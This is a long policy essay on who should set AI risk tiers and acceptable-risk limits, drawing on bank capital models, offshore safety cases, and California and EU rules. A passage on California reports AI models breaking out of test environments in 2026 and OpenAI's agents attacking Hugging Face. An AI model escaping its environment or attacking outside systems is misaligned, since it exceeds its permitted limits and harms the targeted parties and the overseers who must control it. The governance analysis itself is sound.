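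A regulator or company can turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold in three steps. It first sets the limit on risk. Experts then build a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm. Finally, they use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

In an invented example, a regulator decides that one AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The company estimates that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help. Small probabilities roughly add up, so the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 5 in a million (1/10,000 ÷ 20). Biologists then work out what level of help would have that effect, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

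The 1 in 10,000 limit is a decision about how much risk the public must bear, while the 20 groups and the level of help are factual estimates. But the estimates strongly affect which models pass. If the company assumed that only 5 groups would try, the permitted increase per group would rise to 20 in a million, and a more capable model would pass under the same limit.

More expertise would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of the yearly probabilities that different industries and countries accept for an accident killing 1,000 people. The limits ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Britain accepted the higher probability for transporting dangerous substances, while Switzerland accepted only the lower one for fixed installations and tunnels. Both countries have competent engineers, so at least some of that 100,000-fold difference must come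 from what regulators thought people should have to accept.

A regulator who sets such a number has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be under uncertainty. Maritime regulators tried to weigh harms against benefits systematically by using aviation as a benchmark, because it has good data and an excellent safety record. They calculated aviation's benefit, measured by company revenue, for each death it risked, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as a scientific discovery.

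Another method is to look at the risks people already accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of this approach, estimated in 1969 that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Later researchers have disputed the figure, but the distinction is still a problem for AI companies. Chatbot users accept some risk in exchange for a benefit, but an engineered disease could also infect people who never chose to take that risk.

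Measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable can be hard to separate in practice. A company that picks a safety margin is choosing how often to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. That choice depends partly on values, as does the choice of baseline. Company scientists therefore make some decisions on the public's behalf even when they believe they are only measuring risk.

There are also good objections to making risk thresholds binding now. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable because there have been few incidents, nobody fully understands why the models fail, and experts may overlook some paths to harm. A strict limit would also reward a company for producing a low estimate, and a precise figure could make a guess look scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no assessor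 can easily steer the final result. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but they want those decisions to rest mainly on capability thresholds. They conclude, however, that regulators are ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to define acceptable risk.

Later work mostly agrees about who should decide, but makes the point more sharply. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has never settled how much AI risk it accepts, developers have been able to use the language of safety engineering to describe thresholds that nobody can verify. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which concerns AI in uses such as emergency response and medical triage, says that choosing an acceptable failure rate can't be "left to self-certification" and that no major jurisdiction has yet chosen one. Aviation regulators could draw on an accident record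 and existing expectations. Many uses of AI have neither, so a public process would have to create a consensus instead of recording an existing one.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in 2026 that companies still mostly use capability thresholds to decide how much risk to accept, without stating a likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that companies already make these decisions implicitly each time they release a model, in response to the complaint that such decisions are too hard for society to make.

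### When rules about planning work

The AI laws are a form of management-based regulation, which requires firms to study their own hazards, write a plan and, usually, follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from two more familiar ones. Technology-based regulation tells firms what equipment or methods to use, and performance-based regulation tells them what result to achieve, such as a maximum level of pollution. Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to do well when the other two do badly.

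Performance rules work only when the government can measure results cheaply. Technology rules depend on firms being similar and their methods staying the same. Frontier AI doesn't meet the conditions for either kind of rule. The result that matters is the absence of a rare catastrophe, and a year without one is little evidence of how safe a company was. The leading companies build broadly similar systems, but their methods change so fast that a required safeguard could soon be obsolete. Judged by these conditions, company-written plans are a sensible choice.

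Coglianese and Lazer see further advantages in such plans. Managers tend to find their own rules reasonable and may follow them more willingly than a government's. Planning can also uncover improvements that a firm would not otherwise have looked for. Massachusetts required firms that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but did not require them to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey still reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified.

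That result depended on the firms' interests overlapping with the public's, since using fewer chemicals can save money. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show what happens when those interests conflict. Let *M* be the firm's net gain from carrying out its plan, and *P* the penalty it expects for not doing so. A firm that cares only about money will follow the plan if *M* is greater than −*P*. Suppose a promised safeguard would delay an AI release and cost $50 million in sales. *M* is then −$50 million, and an expected penalty of $1 million is too small to make the firm adopt the safeguard, although the damage to its reputation might be enough.

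A larger penalty solves only part of the problem, because the firm also wrote the plan. A firm that must carry out whatever it proposes has a reason to propose something cheap, and may even have a reason not to look for hazards. In one of their examples, a firm that searches has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to it, and a 10% chance of finding one that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force it to make at a cost of $2 million. The search has an expected gain of $100,000 and an expected cost of $200,000, so the firm would rather not search. An AI company has the same reason to avoid a thorough test if it expects the test to trigger expensive safeguards.

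For this reason, the approach depends on a regulator that can judge both the plan and how well the firm carries it out. Where the regulator can't judge the plan, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that minimise their own costs. California's law focuses on whether firms carry out their plans, while the EU's AI Office can judge both, if it has enough skilled staff.

Food safety regulators have struggled to review limits that companies set for themselves. Under US rules from the 1990s, food processors identify the points in production where contamination can occur and choose their own limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Three years after the rules took effect for fish, most fish processors' plans still didn't comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether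 the plan was well designed. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans.

AI regulators have the advantage of overseeing few companies, perhaps a dozen at the frontier. The food and chemical rules covered thousands of sites, which is partly why US agencies reviewed most plans only after firms had started using them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that having so few frontier companies makes the industry relatively easy for the law to follow without a huge increase in government staff. Regulators could therefore read every framework closely, even if they could not test every model.

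Coglianese and Lazer also assume that the government sets the goal and the firm chooses how to reach it, which fits the AI laws less well. A meat processor may choose its own cooking temperature, but it breaks the rules if it ships contaminated food, whatever its plan allowed. The Department of Agriculture added its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. SB 53 defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and the Code lists the risks to cover, but neither sets an acceptable probability. Companies therefore choose part of the goal as well as the means, which goes further than the approach the theory defends.

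### What happened when banks estimated their own risks

Bank capital rules are a useful test because they leave firms only the job of measuring risk. Capital is the money that a bank's owners have put in or left in, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Basel I, the first international agreement on capital, required about the same amount for all ordinary business loans, 8 for every 100 lent without security. This encouraged banks to make risky loans, which paid more interest and needed no extra capital.

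Starting in 2007, the next agreement, Basel II, let large banks use their own models. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a public formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. Banks measured the risk, but regulators decided how much protection each level of risk required. Supervisors had to approve every model before a bank could use it.

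A small change in a bank's default estimate can be worth a lot of money. A bank with 61 of capital that must hold 6.1 for every 100 lent can lend 1,000. If a lower default estimate cuts the requirement to 1.9, it can lend about 3,200 and earn interest on all of it. But if it then loses 3 of every 100 lent, its capital is gone, while a bank with the higher requirement would survive the same loss rate.

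Those two requirements come from real loans. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied German lending between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 used their own models, and most of these were very large. For the loans these banks rated safest, the average estimated chance of default was 0.06%, but the actual default rate was 0.53%. The estimates led to the requirement of 1.9, while the actual defaults would have led to 6.1.

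Low estimates alone might reflect bad luck, because the period included a recession. Behn and colleagues separated luck from incentives by using Germany's gradual introduction of the rules, in which each bank moved its loan portfolios to the new system in stages as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, a company could have loans from two banks when the estimate determined how much capital the bank needed for only one of the loans. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, so their estimates should have been similar.

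Banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The difference remained when Behn and colleagues controlled for differences between banks. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of all the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

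Other results point to incentives as the cause. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower risk estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same borrowers. The gap between estimates and outcomes was widest for the safest borrowers, where the formula rewarded a small reduction most. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower risk estimates, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported.

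Behn and colleagues found no sudden drop in estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. The bias was larger in loans made after the reform. They don't accuse the banks of fraud, but think banks may have stopped paying attention to unfavourable information that was hard for a supervisor to check, such as doubts about a borrower's managers. An AI company's estimates could become biased in the same way, without anyone falsifying a number, if the company followed up on encouraging test results more eagerly than on worrying ones.

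The banks were good at ranking borrowers by how likely they were to default, and their approved models did this slightly better than the unapproved ones. But the approved models underestimated the overall level of risk. Similarly, an AI company may be good at judging which of its models are more dangerous but poor at judging whether any of them is safe enough.

Regulators later limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. In 2017, the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, agreed on an *output floor* of 72.5%. A bank that uses its own models must also use a standard method to calculate its total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement is based. The total it uses to set the requirement may not be less than 72.5% of the standard total. Suppose the standard method gives €1,000 million and the bank's models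 give €500 million. At 8%, the bank would need €80 million of capital under the standard method and €40 million under its models. The floor raises its total to €725 million and its requirement to €58 million.

The floor limits the saving from a low risk estimate to 27.5%, so the bank has less to gain from underestimating risk. But the floor doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and it also forces a bank whose loans really are very safe to hold more capital than it needs. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour still simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk estimates. They also note that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. Any government with a leading AI company would face a similar conflict.

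Biased risk estimates may be harder to detect in AI than in banking, and banking's remedy would be harder to apply. Loans default often enough for economists to discover that banks' estimates were too low, whereas a biased estimate of pandemic risk might not come to light until a pandemic happened. AI companies' estimates are also harder to compare than two banks' estimates for the same borrower, because the companies assess different models with different tests. Regulators couldn't copy the output floor today, because there is no standard method of measuring AI risk on which to base the 72.5% calculation.

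On the other hand, a bank's savings followed automatically from its estimate, while an AI company's gain from a lenient tier is less certain and its reputation is more exposed. AI companies have sometimes erred towards caution, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The AI Office can also test a model directly, which is easier than checking thousands of judgements about borrowers. The German evidence shows that sophisticated firms understated their risks under closer supervision than AI companies have now, and with less freedom, since the banks never chose the formula, but it doesn't prove that AI companies will do the same.

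### Offshore safety cases

Britain's offshore oil rules give operators more freedom than banks have, but add an approval step. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended replacing many detailed rules with a *safety case*, a document in which the operator identifies the major hazards of its installation and shows that it has controlled them. Regulations have required one since 1992.

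The operator sets the performance standards for its safety-critical equipment, such as how quickly a valve must close or how long a refuge must withstand a fire. Independent specialists check that the equipment meets them. The operator can't run the installation until the regulator has accepted the safety case, and it needs acceptance again before making a material change. If a company's AI framework worked this way, the company would still write its tiers, but it couldn't use a new tier or loosen an old one until someone outside the company had agreed.

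Operators also don't decide what counts as safe enough. British law requires them to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that Koessler and colleagues trace to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An operator may stop adding safeguards only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find the standard vague, but it gives the regulator a reason to reject a plan that the operator finds acceptable. SB 53 has no equivalent. The Code's requirement that tiers be "appropriate" comes closer, although companies don't need the AI Office to accept their tiers in advance.

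This comparison is weaker than it may look. A platform stays in one place, its hazards fall mainly on the people working there, and engineers understand fires and blowouts from decades of experience. A model can change within weeks, anyone may be able to copy it if its weights leak, and the people at risk could be anywhere. An inspector can have a suspect valve tested before the platform starts up, but there is no comparable test for a company's claim that its model could not help start a pandemic, so the inspector would have to judge that claim largely on the company's reasoning.

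## How could public bodies or independent experts take over the definitions?

A public body can gain control over a company's tiers without writing them if it has the power to reject them, as Britain's offshore regulator can reject a safety case. Some proposals for AI would let a government write part of the definition, some would let an outsider check or criticise it, and others would make companies describe their tiers in a common format. By December 2026, none of these proposals had ended a company's control over a definition.

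### State standards in California

California returned to the question after AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026. SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The Legislature wrote that threshold itself, so a public definition can also be too narrow.

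Governor Newsom responded in September with an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In the order, he convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, told agencies to speed up the implementation of two new laws on independent auditors, and asked how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm.

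The resulting report came out on 18 November. The first recommendation in the Governor of California's summary is that "the state, not companies themselves," should set baseline standards. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

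The announced recommendations don't specify what a baseline standard would contain. A capability threshold would replace part of each company's tiers, and a limit on the probability of harm would replace its acceptance criterion. A list of required tests and procedures would let the company keep setting both. The standards would also apply to "all AI companies". Read literally, that would extend safety duties far beyond the developers that meet SB 53's compute and revenue tests.

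A shutdown order would leave the company's tiers unchanged but override the decision the company based on them. The cap on self-improvement would require the state to define a danger that SB 53 doesn't list separately. The summary describes a model that designs its successor "without human input", which is well beyond Anthropic's own threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If the state used that description to trigger the cap, companies' tiers would still provide the only earlier warning.

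Newsom can't make these changes by executive order, because SB 53 leaves the thresholds to developers and gives no agency the power to replace them. The Legislature would have to choose an agency, authorise it to adopt binding standards, and decide what happens when a company's tier definition is weaker than the state's. The agency would also need access to models and test results, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

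Political support for such a law has grown only recently. In September, neither candidate for governor had committed to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was promising to move quickly on legislation in January and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

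A smaller amendment could add capability thresholds to the Department of Technology's yearly review of who SB 53 covers. That review draws on technological developments, international standards and the views of interested parties, according to the Governor of California (2025). The Department would then be responsible for comparing companies' definitions each year and could recommend a common one, though companies would keep their own until the Legislature acted. The Department would need unredacted frameworks to do this well.

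The California Chamber of Commerce doubts that a small public body could write good standards. It objected to an earlier version of SB 813, one of the two auditing laws, that would have created a seven-member standards commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, the Chamber argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's ordinary rule-making process, which allows for public comment and court review.

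These objections are fair against a body that regulates all AI but weaker against one that defines tiers for frontier models. Such a body would need expertise in only a few dangers and would oversee perhaps a dozen developers. The Legislature could also require it to follow the ordinary process. Because that process is slow, the body would do better to define each tier by a level of danger than by a score on a particular test.

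TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that different state standards could conflict, and pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. If the standards are minimums, a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. That doesn't work if the states use incompatible tests, since nobody could tell which standard was strictest.

### Does a verifier check compliance or judge the tiers?

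An independent verifier can check whether a company followed its own framework, as auditors in Illinois will do from 2028, but a company with dangerously lax tiers could pass that check every year. A verifier can instead judge whether the tiers themselves are good enough.

SB 813, which became law in September 2026, allows for the second kind. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*. The enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) requires these organisations to be expert in assessing the risks of AI models and in identifying metrics for doing so. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. A verifier could therefore test company B's model, from the earlier invented example, on a different scale and find it dangerous even though it fell below B's cyber tier. The agency would also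 have some influence over the definitions, because it could presumably reject applicants with weak methods.

But no developer has to hire a verifier. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company that fails to meet a standard developed under the law isn't liable for that reason alone. If someone sues a developer over harm that a model caused, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

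Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given outsiders more control. Under the first version, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify models, and certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Legislators weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then dropped the presumption.

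Under the July 2026 version of the bill, the standards commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and more demanding "advanced safety" standards. Under the advanced standards, a verifier would have assessed whether a model's risk was "appropriate" given its uses and the likelihood and severity of harm. This would have been a public but voluntary criterion for acceptable risk. The Legislature removed the commission and both sets of standards before passing the bill.

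The companion law, AB 1405, requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. SB 813 defines an ordinary AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor could therefore check whether a company had followed its tiers, but would need the further designation under SB 813 to be recognised as an expert on the risks themselves.

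Two other proposals, both from June 2026, go further than California's laws. A discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The verifier would assess both the company's compliance and the adequacy of its framework. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators review each developer's risk report and publish any disagreement with its main conclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as aviation regulators can with aircraft.

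| Arrangement | Does the outsider check compliance with the company's framework? | Can the outsider judge whether the tiers are good enough? | Must the company take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yes | The law doesn't ask for this | Yes |
| California verifier under SB 813 | Only if hired to do so | Yes, by using its own measures of risk | No |
| Federal discussion draft | Yes | Yes, through the adequacy of the whole framework | Yes, if Congress passes it |
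| Anthropic's proposal | Not its main purpose | Partly, by disputing the company's estimate of the risk | Yes, if a legislature adopts it |

In its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR questioned the company's finding that its models were below the AI research threshold, but agreed with its overall judgement of the risk. A reviewer can therefore usefully assess a model's risk even when it is unclear whether the model has crossed a threshold.

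However, METR could not change the threshold, and Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence METR could publish. A voluntary reviewer can embarrass a company that sets a poor threshold, but the company can keep the threshold or stop inviting the reviewer.

Verifiers may also depend on the companies they assess. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on McNerney's website. METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but few independent groups could have paid for the same work themselves.

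SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the most direct form of pressure, but a company could still legally choose the verifier with the most lenient methods, and strict verifiers could lose customers. The agency can suspend a verifier whose objectivity is in doubt, and verifiers must report summaries of their methods each year, which should make unusually lenient methods easier to spot. Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding, which would address the incentive to be lenient more directly.

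At a workshop in July 2026, the EU's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The scores would help the Office decide how far to trust an evaluation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. An evaluator with a perfect score might still be testing a model against a tier that the company wrote, so the Office would have to judge the tier separately.

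### Four routes in the EU

The AI Office can already contest a company's tiers case by case. The EU has four main options for defining tiers for the whole industry.

| Route | Who would write the definition | What it would take | Whom it would affect | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | AI Office | A published document | Signatories, who must read the Code in line with it | The Code's chairs have asked for continuing guidance |
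| Revised Code | Drafters working with the AI Office and providers | A new text, and companies willing to sign it | Signatories directly, others indirectly | The chairs suggested a review every two years, which would mean mid-2027 |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | A request from the Commission, then years of drafting | Any provider that chooses to follow it | The Commission had requested none for these models by October 2026 |
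| Common rules under Article 56 | Commission | A finding that the Code is inadequate, then an implementing act | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the Code as adequate |

Issuing guidance would be the quickest option. The Office could say that it will treat a tier as measurable only if the company names a test and a score, or that a cyber tier is not "appropriate" if it excludes models that help criminals but still need human direction. Companies might object that the Office was restoring the common scale that the drafters removed. The Office could reply that it was only explaining how it would apply words already in the Code, which would be convincing for the meaning of "measurable" but less so if the guidance set the same numerical threshold for every company.

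A revised Code could include a common scale without that difficulty. Companies can refuse to sign the Code, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission also uses it as a reference when assessing other methods of compliance. A stricter Code would therefore put some pressure on companies that hadn't signed it.

Standards bodies have the technical expertise that the California Chamber of Commerce said a small commission lacked, and a harmonised standard would give companies the presumption of conformity that the Code doesn't. But the Chamber also says their work takes thousands of experts many years, so a standard for test scores could be obsolete before it is finished. Standards bodies would be better suited to methods that change slowly, such as how to estimate a safety margin. Committees of technical experts, many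 of whom work for the industry, are also poorly suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept.

Common rules would cover the most companies, since they would also bind Meta and others that haven't signed the Code. Article 56 lets the Commission adopt them if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, subject to a vote by a committee of member states. The Commission would first have to reverse its favourable judgement of the Code. It might do so if several companies complied with the Code and still released models that the Office considered dangerous.

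An implementing act can specify how companies meet their existing duties but can't create new ones. A company could argue in court that an EU-wide limit on acceptable risk was a new duty. The Commission's best answer would be that Article 55 already requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, and nobody can tell whether a company has done enough without some idea of how much risk is allowed to remain. Even if the Commission never adopted such an act, the power to do so could help the AI Office negotiate, because companies might prefer a stricter Code they had helped write to rules written without them.

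### Shared tiers and shared descriptions

Companies and researchers could also agree on definitions before any regulator adopts them. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to start work on a "gold standard" for risk tiers. The resulting paper, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), defines tiers by expected harm instead of capability, with labels such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

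Caputo and colleagues would use numerical estimates where possible and describe representative scenarios where numbers aren't reliable. They would define tiers by capability alone only if scenarios don't work either. The Code, published a month later, puts capability first and makes risk estimates optional. The two approaches differ less in practice, because Caputo and colleagues expect capability tests to remain the basis for most risk assessment and acknowledge that the severity of a loss of control is hard to estimate at all.

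They suggest cybersecurity as a promising place to begin. Defenders have long measured cyber risk, organisations report many attacks, and AI will probably cause small incidents before large ones. Forecasters can therefore check their estimates against a record of incidents, which they would not have for a biological tier.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to connect shared tiers to safeguards. In the first, the public sets a limit on risk and companies choose how to meet it. Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of serious harm and a model starts at 4%. A company could meet the limit with filters that halve the risk and identity checks that independently halve it again, or with one security measure that cuts the risk by three-quarters, whichever is cheaper. In the second, a regulator prescribes the safeguards for each tier, regardless of their cost.

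The first design rewards companies for inventing cheaper safeguards, but it relies on their own risk estimates. A company that wrongly claimed its filters halved the risk would stay over the limit without anyone noticing. Prescribed safeguards are easier to inspect. Prescribing them makes most sense for measures nearly every expert would want anyway, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

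Caputo and colleagues conclude that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society accepts. They leave the method open but mention surveys of the people affected and studies of the risks people already take. Their tiers have no legal force unless a regulator adopts them or enough companies use them for the laws' references to best practice to take effect.

An industry body could set common tiers. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded, published a preliminary classification of biological safety tests in December 2024. If it also agreed on common tiers, SB 53 would require each large developer to describe how it incorporates them as "industry-consensus best practices", and under the Code the tiers would be strong evidence of what providers accept as best practice. Outsiders could then compare companies more easily. But the companies would still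 collectively control the definitions, and a lenient standard they all shared would be harder to challenge than one company's lenient standard.

GovAI's October 2026 report is narrower and concentrates on biological risk. Its nine recommendations are meant to make companies' assessments easier to compare. Providers would report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks, and link each capability threshold to a named response. They would also assess *trusted access*, in which a company gives vetted customers, such as research laboratories, a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Two companies' public products might pose the same risk while their trusted-access versions differed greatly.

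Companies could adopt many of these recommendations under the current Code, while some need new guidance or a revised Code. Real companies like the invented A and B are hard to compare. A standard format would help by letting the AI Office see whether two companies had set different tier boundaries for similar results, though it wouldn't specify where a tier should begin.

Some choices would go unnoticed even with a standard format, because companies present them as technical details. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task had it not refused. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but nothing required the company to present it as a choice.

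If companies must all use the same threshold, they also need to use the same scoring rules, because the way they count refusals can change a model's tier. If a model is given 100 tasks and solves 50, fails 30 and refuses 20, a company that counts refusals as successes reports a score of 70, while one that counts them as failures reports 50. If the shared tier began at 60, the first company would have to add safeguards and the second would not, even though the model is the same.

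Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which a company has to make a value judgement. Companies would state what they decided at each point and on what principle. The Office could then see which positions were common, which companies were consistent outliers, and why. The next revision of the Code would introduce the taxonomy, although the Office could draft a first version from existing public documents.

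The taxonomy alone wouldn't stop a company from choosing badly, because companies would remain free to choose. Martino Lena considers it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. The taxonomy could still help regulators set public standards later, because they can hardly standardise choices they don't know companies are making.

### A legal minimum with freedom above it

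A law could define one minimum tier for each major danger and the safeguards every company must apply once a model reaches that tier. Companies could still set stricter thresholds and add tiers of their own.

Suppose a regulator adds a minimum tier to the invented example, where A's cyber tier begins at 50 tasks and B's at 75. The minimum tier begins at 55 on the same test, and both companies' models score 60. B would have to check customers' identities and filter dangerous requests, as A already does, even though B's own framework wouldn't require this at that score. The regulator would have closed the most dangerous gap between the two companies without changing the rest of either framework.

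Biological weapons may be the easiest danger to start with. Most leading companies already have similar tiers for help with known weapons, so a legislature could put their common description into law. Companies would still choose the tests, so a regulator would need the power to reject a test that set the bar too high. Manipulation would be a poor starting point, because even METR left the tier for it blank.

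However, companies can come to treat a legal minimum as the most they should do. If A's next model scored 52, A's own framework would require it to add safeguards, and failing to do so would violate SB 53. B could release an identical model without them, so A would have a reason to raise its threshold to 55. A legislature could reduce this problem by treating breaches of stricter voluntary tiers more leniently, for instance by requiring the company to correct and explain the breach before any penalty applied. The company would still have to tell the truth about what it had done.

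Another intermediate design would let companies define all the tiers but restrict how they change them. To loosen a tier, a company would have to notify the regulator and give it time to object, perhaps 30 days. If B wanted to raise its threshold from 75 to 90 after a model scored 80, the old threshold would apply during that period. Stricter tiers could take effect immediately.

Governments could also supply some of the information behind a tier, such as estimates of what malicious groups can do, as Caputo and colleagues suggest. The biological threshold calculated earlier depended heavily on how many groups the company expected to attempt an attack. If an intelligence agency gave every company the same estimate of that number, no company could justify a more capable model by assuming fewer attackers. But the agency might have to keep the estimate secret, which would make the tiers harder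 for the public to check.
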